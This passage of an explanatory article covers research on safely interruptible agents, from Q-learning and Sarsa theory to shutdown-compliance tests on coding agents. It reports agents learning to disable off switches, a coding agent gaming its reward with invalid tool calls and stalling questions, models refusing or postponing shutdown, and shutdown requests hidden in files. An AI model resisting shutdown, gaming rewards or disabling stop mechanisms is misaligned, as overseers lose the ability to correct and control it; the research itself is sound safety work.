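θₜ describes the agent and not the person, so an agent early in training will sometimes ignore the button. Orseau and Armstrong allow this because an agent that always obeys in the same place may never find out what lies beyond it. They prove that two schedules leave enough room for exploration. One sets θ to 1 - c/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state and c is a constant of at most 1. With c at 1, the agent obeys 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. The other schedule, 1 - c/log t, reaches 90%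 after about 22,000 steps but 99% only after roughly 10⁴³. A smaller c makes the agent obedient sooner and slows its exploration. These schedules have to work even for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, expect faster ones to be usable in practice.

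### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of values Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. When an action earns r and leads to s′, they move its value towards different targets:

- Q-learning uses r + γ times the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′;
- Sarsa uses r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

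An interruption changes the agent's next action, so it affects Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this with an example that has two states and a discount factor γ of 0.5. In state 1, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to state 2. In state 2 it can earn 1 again, but an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, earning 1 at every step is worth 2, and staying in state 1 is worth 1.8. Once the agent obeys at least half of the interruptions, moving to state 2 is worth no more than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in state 1, where it is never interrupted. Q-learning still values the move at 2, so it keeps going to state 2 and losing reward when it is interrupted.

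Safe Sarsa is a small repair to Sarsa that draws the next action, a′, from the agent's own policy instead of using the action that the interruption forced.

The proofs for both algorithms require a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while its random exploration fades. Rainbow estimates values with a neural network, so its success in the off-switch world is consistent with the theorem but not covered by it. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safe so easily.

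They also prove a weaker form of the property for an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent. They offer the agent as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. Researchers have since examined this worry with shutdown tests on language models.

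Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between their agents to off-policy learning, which Rainbow uses and A2C doesn't. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that off-policy learning doesn't determine whether an agent presses the button. Of the four algorithms it tested in the off-switch world, Q-learning and a version of Safe Sarsa mostly didn't press the button, although individual runs of the latter became less consistent late in training. Ordinary Sarsa did press it, as did an evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and favours the ones that earn the most. Safe Sarsa and ordinary Sarsa both learn about their own current policy, so the difference in their behaviour depends on whether the forced action enters the learning target.

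In another gridworld, a robot can drink a flask of whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves are then replaced by random ones. The algorithms that left the button alone did badly here. They drank the whisky because they ignored the random moves, just as they had ignored the interruptions. Langlois and Everitt conclude that one algorithm can do well in both gridworlds only if the designer can choose, for each kind of interference, whether the algorithm treats it as a replaced action or as part of how the world works.

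### When the interruption ends the episode

In Orseau and Armstrong's work, an interruption replaces the agent's actions, and the agent continues to collect reward. A passenger's stop instead ends the drive. If the programmer records the stop as a termination, the learning target is r for both Q-learning and Sarsa, because there is no next action to value. A car that uses Q-learning will therefore learn to avoid stops, or to seek them if its rewards are negative, and Orseau and Armstrong's theorem does not prevent this.

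Its reasoning does carry over to stops recorded as truncations. Q-learning's target after such a stop is the same as if the drive had continued, so the stop affects only which states the car visits next. If the car still tries every action in every state often enough, its value estimates converge to what they would have been without a button. A passenger who always stops the car at the same point breaks this condition, for the same reason that Orseau and Armstrong's agent must not always obey interruptions.

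The programmer can also keep the episode running after an interruption. In the off-switch world, the interrupted robot stays frozen as the episode continues, so the shutdown becomes a long series of replaced actions.

### Paying the agent what it loses

An older proposal, called compensation or utility indifference, keeps the interruption but gives the agent a compensatory reward that cancels the resulting bias. Orseau and Armstrong credit the idea to a 2015 paper by Armstrong. In the same year, Soares and colleagues used it to make agents indifferent to a future change in their own goals.

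The following derivation, which does not come from these papers, connects compensation with truncation. Suppose a stop follows a step that earned r and led to state s′. The programmer records a termination but adds a payment c to the last reward:

target with the stop = r + c

Without the stop, the target would have been

target without the stop = r + γV(s′)

The agent is indifferent if the two are equal, which requires c = γV(s′), the value it lost by being stopped. Substituting this c into the first line gives r + γV(s′), the target for a truncation, so a programmer who records a stop as a truncation already compensates the agent in full. In the earlier example, with γ at 0.99, this compensation is 49.5.

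The equivalence extends to faults caused by errors in the agent's value estimates. The reward for being stopped depends on the agent's own estimate of V(s′), so if that estimate is 50 and the true value is 20, the agent receives 29.7 too much and has a reason to seek a stop in that state.

Removing interrupted histories from the learning data does not compensate for the interruptions, and Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that it is likely to introduce a bias of its own. Suppose a car overtakes on a bend 100 times. In 50 cases the road is clear and the outcome is worth 60. In the other 50 the car meets a lorry and the outcome is worth 0. The passenger stops the car in 45 of the lorry cases. The average over all 100 cases is 30, but if the programmer deletes the 45 stopped cases, the average of the remaining 55 is 54.5, which makes overtaking on bends look almost twice as good as it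 is. Truncation keeps all 100 cases, and the agent can learn the value of meeting a lorry from the five cases in which the passenger did not intervene.

A common summary of the idea, given in Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility*, is that after an interruption the agent should update roughly as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. Taken literally, this has the same flaw. An agent that followed it on the bend would leave its estimate unchanged at every stop, and the estimate would again settle at 54.5. The compensating reward has to match what the agent could expect after it met the lorry, not what it expected before.

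### Interruptions that affect other agents

Deleting interrupted steps is safe in some circumstances, and El Mhamdi and colleagues use this method to extend safe interruptibility to several agents. In their example, Adam's self-driving car travels ahead of Bob's on a narrow road. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for following too closely. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, because the penalty for following closely is smaller than the reward it loses when Adam brakes. Adam is then afraid to brake even when there is snow on the road, although his brake still works.

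Even when each agent uses Q-learning, interrupting one can change what another learns. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match. Agent B currently prefers 1 but picks at random one time in five, so it chooses 0 on 10% of steps. If interruptions force it to choose 1 on 90% of steps, it chooses 0 on only 1%. Agent A, which sees only its own choices, will value choosing 0 at 0.1 without the interruptions and 0.01 with them.

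The best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the original definition. Their version requires that the agents keep exploring and that, given the current state, actions and estimates, the next update doesn't depend on how often any agent obeys an interruption. Agents that observe everyone's actions and learn a value for each combination can meet these requirements with Q-learning. But ten cars with three actions each have 59,049 combinations, so designers often let each agent learn only about its own actions.

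Such agents meet the definition if they receive a signal whenever any of them is interrupted and discard those steps. The proof assumes that the chance of an interruption depends on the state and the chosen actions, but not on what happens next. Adam satisfies this assumption if his decision to brake comes before the cars move, but the passenger on the bend doesn't, because he reacts to the lorry.

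### No reason to keep the button working

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2016 announcement, *New paper safely interruptible agents*, places the paper within the wider problem of corrigibility, which is how to build an advanced agent that lets people correct what they see as their mistakes in building it. Soares and colleagues had raised the main objection to indifference in their 2015 paper on corrigibility, which is that an agent that doesn't care whether it is stopped has no reason to keep the stop mechanism working.

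In the off-switch world, Rainbow left the button alone because reaching it took extra steps. If the button lay on the shortest path to the goal, an indifferent robot would step on it in every episode and disable its own off switch, even though disabling it would neither benefit nor harm the robot. Such a robot would also drive over the cable of an emergency stop to save a second. If it built or started another machine, it would have no reason to give that machine a working off switch.

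Indifferent agents also don't prepare for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong consider a robot whose operator interrupts it every night at 2am. The operator would want it to accept the interruption and bring its work to a safe point beforehand, but a robot that plans as if no interruption will come would start a delicate job at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

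One reply to the main objection is that a designer can put the interruption mechanism where the agent can't easily damage it. In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, obedience is built into the agent's program, and a digitally signed message can trigger it. Leike and colleagues suggest teaching the agent a reward function that penalises disabling any interruption mechanism, although the agent would then have to recognise mechanisms it hadn't encountered in training.

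Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an agent that remains uncertain about the true reward. For this agent, a person's decision to stop it is evidence that continuing would be a mistake, so it has a reason to keep its stop button working. That reason weakens as the agent becomes more certain of the reward or less confident in the person's judgement.

### Teaching an agent to leave the button alone

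In *PARENTING*, Frye and Feige (2019) tested a way to teach such preferences. In unfamiliar surroundings, their agent sometimes pauses, proposes two actions and asks a "parent" which is better. Elsewhere, it records short clips of its behaviour, and the parent compares them in pairs. This feedback trains the policy directly to predict which action the parent prefers. Because the agent isn't trying to accumulate reward during this training, being stopped carries no implicit penalty.

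Frye and Feige gave the agent 50 such queries in the off-switch world and then checked whether its preferred route led over the button. They repeated this procedure 100 times, and the agent never pressed the button.

However, a program answered the queries in place of a person. Frye and Feige designed this simulated parent to give perfect feedback, and they assumed that a parent would never favour a clip in which the agent avoided an interruption. Real supervisors are less consistent, as the operators in the GAINS study showed when they judged the same videos several times.

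The agent had also already learned to navigate ordinary mazes quickly. The quickest route to this goal bypasses the button, so the agent might have left the button alone even without any queries. Frye and Feige report no test of that. The clips were one step long, so the parent judged only single moves, never a plan to disable the switch.

Even taken at face value, 0 presses in 100 runs is compatible with a true press rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence, in this one small world. The test can show that training doesn't destroy a consistent teacher's preference in a simple case, but not that the agent would recognise an off switch that looked different.

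### What an indifferent agent fails to learn

Langlois and Everitt also built a task in which indifference leads to repeated failure. An agent chooses between doing a job for real or in a simulation, and a flaw in the reward function gives it extra reward for cheating in either place. If it chooses the real job, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the agent cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent loses 3 points.

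In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and the modified Sarsa learned to choose the real job and cheat. The supervisor kept catching them, but they never changed their behaviour. The evolution strategy earned the most by working honestly in the simulation and cheating in reality. Langlois and Everitt say the agents that were caught are arguably preferable, because their failure makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor, who can then correct the reward function.

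A passenger can press the stop button but can't change the car's reward function. If the programmer compensates the car for the reward it loses at each stop, fast driving in the hypothetical drive remains twice as valuable as gentle driving. The nervous passenger can therefore press the button on every trip without making the next one any gentler.

Adding a stop penalty, as Pronovost and colleagues do, lets the car learn from the passenger but also gives it a reason to avoid the button. With the nervous passenger, gentle driving overtakes fast driving at a penalty of about 20.4. At that penalty, both are worth about 98 points, while fast driving with a disabled button would be worth 200. The car would therefore gain at least 102 points by disabling the button under any penalty large enough to make it drive gently.

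One way to reduce this conflict is to penalize the car for how it drives instead of for being stopped. TermPG does this with a penalty based on costs it estimates from earlier stops. If the programmer also records the stops as truncations, the car gains nothing by disabling the button, because it is still penalized for driving fast. This works only while the cost estimates stay fixed. If they continue to update after the car has disabled the button, every further step without a stop will count as evidence that the passenger is content, and the estimated cost of fast driving will fall.

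## What users' stops say about language-model agents

Programs and small groups of supervisors provided nearly all the stops in the earlier cases, whereas large numbers of people interrupt coding agents during ordinary work. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. The user types a request and can interrupt at any moment while the agent works on it.

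Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The paper's basic unit is the turn, which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The session can continue after an interruption, so an interruption is a stop if the training program treats each turn as an episode, but closer to a takeover if the episode is the whole session.

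The figures cover all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users interrupted around 9%. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Anthropic attributes both trends to how users supervise the agent. By default, Claude Code asks permission for each action, so new users can block a bad one before it happens and have little reason to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let the agent run and stop it when something goes wrong. The same objection to the same edit can therefore appear as a block from a new user or a stop from an experienced one.

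Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within five months of signing up averaged about five a day, so these users may have been atypical from the start.

### Reasons for interrupting

For a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Anthropic had Claude classify why the user stepped in. The common reasons were:

- to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%);
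- because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%);
- because the user had received enough help to continue alone (7%);
- because the user wanted to take the next step, such as testing (7%);
- to change the requirements (5%).

The last three make up 19% of interruptions and aren't complaints about the agent. The largest group includes both the agent's mistakes and cases where the user forgot to provide information. A turn can also contain ten or more actions. If users are as inconsistent in their timing as robot operators, the timing of an interruption won't be enough to identify which action was at fault.

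The agent can also end a turn by asking a question. Anthropic found that, in 500,000 sessions, the agent stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for asking, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order, with users interrupting more often than the agent asked for clarification. The dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to share their logs publicly. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the final code the agent wrote. These developers are early adopters, so neither result necessarily holds for all users.

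Baumann and colleagues also counted objections that users typed after a turn had finished, such as corrections and reports that the code failed. These objections, which a language model classified, followed about 46% of prompts. With interruptions included, users objected to about half of all turns. Only about one in eleven of these objections was an interruption, so a reward based on stops alone would miss most of the dissatisfaction.

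### The same behaviour with two different scores

In a constructed example, a coding agent can edit the code immediately or ask the user a question first. Immediate edits are wrong 10% of the time. New users notice and interrupt half of the wrong edits, and experienced users interrupt 90%. The resulting interruption rates of 5% and 9% match those in Anthropic's study. Each interruption gives the agent a reward of -1. Nobody interrupts a question, but the delay gives the agent a reward of -0.07.

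| User | Average reward for editing at once | Average reward for asking first | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | -0.05 | -0.07 | Edit at once |
| Experienced | -0.09 | -0.07 | Ask first |

The edits are equally good in both rows. If the agent can tell from users' writing which group they belong to, it will ask questions of those who would have caught its mistakes anyway and make unannounced edits for those who miss half of its mistakes.

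If the agent can't tell newcomers from other users, its behaviour depends on the mix of the two. Editing at once yields an average reward of -0.08 when newcomers account for 25% of turns, so the agent learns to ask first. At 75%, the average is -0.06 and the agent stops asking. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so a developer could see such a shift within weeks.

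The designer could divide each penalty by the share of mistakes that the group notices, which would give an average of -0.10 for both groups, but can't determine that share from the stops alone. A stop rate of 5% could mean that 10% of edits are wrong and users notice half, or that 5% are wrong and users notice all. To distinguish these cases, the designer needs another measure of the edits, such as tests or expert review.

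A reward built from abandoned sessions could have the opposite bias. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to rate users' expertise in about 400,000 sessions. Among sessions that ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19%, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. "Abandoned" means that the session failed and produced no code. The comparison adjusts for the type and estimated value of the work, but novices may still have given the agent worse instructions. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, whereas experience in the earlier study meant time with the product, so these novices may not be new to the product.

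Stops can also affect the reward indirectly. Baumann and colleagues inspected the 50 sessions that a language model had rated least successful and found that one of the most common problems was an interruption that ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful. A developer who trained an agent on such ratings would penalise it for some stops without intending to.

The absence of a stop is not a reliable sign of good behaviour either. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to code reported incidents of harm from AI, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained. In some of them, nobody had the authority or the technical means to intervene.

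### What developers have trained on

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published two accounts of training models on users' responses. The first concerns Tab, which suggests the next edit while a person types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, a suggestion has an expected reward of

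0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code. After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main gain was fewer unwanted suggestions.

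Rejections are harder to record than acceptances because they require some interpretation. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. Under this rule, a suggestion is also counted as rejected when the user spends more than 10 seconds reading it carefully or answering the phone.

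Cursor's second account, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains Composer, a coding agent that works on longer tasks. In a cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects users' responses, converts them into rewards and updates the model. The updated agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often than the previous version's, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

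At first, Cursor's training program discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid request to one of its tools. The agent learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. The same problem could arise if a developer discarded interrupted turns. An agent that expected an average reward of -0.8 for finishing a hopeless task would do better to provoke an interruption and have the turn removed from the data.

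The second side effect resembles the constructed choice between editing and asking. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the agent was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

Neither Cursor nor RLinf documents training on interruptions or abandoned sessions. Cursor doesn't list every signal it uses for Composer, so it could be using stops, but the public evidence covers acceptances, rejections and other responses to finished work. How an agent changes when a developer trains it directly on users' stops is an open question.

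### Do agents stop when told to?

Other researchers have tested whether trained agents comply with an instruction to stop. These tests measure only how an agent responds after training, whereas the theory of interruptibility is about what an agent learns from being interrupted.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts a shutdown request into the record of a partly finished task and asks a model to respond. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request came from a trusted operator. Postponing, refusing or proposing more work counts as non-compliance.

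They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software repairs, Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of command-line tasks, and the developer sessions in SWE-chat. Each task was combined with six requests at ten points, for 63,000 tests in all. On the first two sources, they also ran 300 tests per model with no trusted operator and no signature check. The table gives the percentage of responses that didn't comply:

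| Model | Software repairs, with check | Software repairs, without | Command line, with check | Command line, without | Developer sessions, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
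| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0 | 23.0 | 0 |

The models complied in the great majority of cases when the check was available. Non-compliance was usually much higher without it, but the two conditions also differed in their instructions and the number of points tested.

An agent that can't verify a request has some reason to ignore it. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during command-line tasks. Here the correct response was to continue. Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok in 15, Fable in one and Qwen in none. Training an agent to obey every message that looks like a stop request would make it easy to sabotage.

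Some of the recorded non-compliance may come from confusion about the available commands. In developer sessions, the agent accepted the shutdown and asked for no delay, but chose the command for postponing, in 18.5% of the non-compliant responses that had a reason label. Excluding these responses would lower the overall non-compliance rate for developer sessions from 1.4% to about 1.1%.

The tests would also count an agent as fully compliant if it prevented the request from being sent. And models may behave better when they recognise a test. Two other language models scored transcripts on how much they looked like an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts received average scores of 0.95 and 0.98, compared with 0.79 for the developer sessions. Transcripts from real deployment averaged 0.81, so by this measure the developer sessions were about as realistic as real use.

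### Does rewarding task completion cause resistance?

One hypothesis is that agents resist a stop because their training rewarded them for finishing tasks. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for completing a task and nothing otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If completion is certain, a stop recorded as a termination loses the agent 0.37 in discounted reward when completion is 100 steps away, and 0.95 when it is five steps away. An agent that had experienced such stops in training would learn to avoid them. Even without that experience, an agent might acquire a general habit of continuing until the work is done.

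Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, 26% to 34% of the non-compliant responses in each source included a statement that the task took priority or was nearly finished. Of the six requests, the one explaining that the task had been cancelled, which leaves nothing to complete, had the lowest non-compliance in all three sources. On software repairs, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the task to 1.2% near the end, as the calculation predicts.

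But the other two sources don't show this rise. On command-line tasks, non-compliance peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, and in developer sessions it stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%. The most common stated reason on command-line tasks was that the request looked suspicious, given in 38.6% of non-compliant responses. An agent's stated reason may differ from the cause of its behaviour.

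Earlier experiments suggest that unclear instructions explain much of the resistance to shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and announced a shutdown partway through. Three of the most capable models at the time, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

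Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same setting and attributed the model's resistance to a mistaken attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. The resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. According to Thorstad, it also disappeared in three models that were told they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. This is evidence against a general drive for self-preservation, at least in this task.

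It is weaker evidence about the reward for completion, because a model that follows its prompt literally would put the task first if the prompt seemed to require that, whatever its training had rewarded. But training could also lead a model to read an ambiguous prompt that way, and Grok 4 persisted even after a direct instruction, which is hard to attribute to ambiguity alone.

Other tendencies may come from models' training text. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest the models may be reproducing human patterns of protecting others, or a general aversion to harming other agents. A reward for completing its own task doesn't obviously explain why a model would protect another, though this behaviour may have a different cause from resistance to its own shutdown.

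The shutdown tests compared finished models whose training differed in many ways, so they can't isolate the effect of one reward. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same tasks with the same interruptions, recording them as terminations for one copy and as truncations for the other. If the copy trained with terminations then resisted stops more often under identical instructions, the lost reward for completion would be the likely cause.
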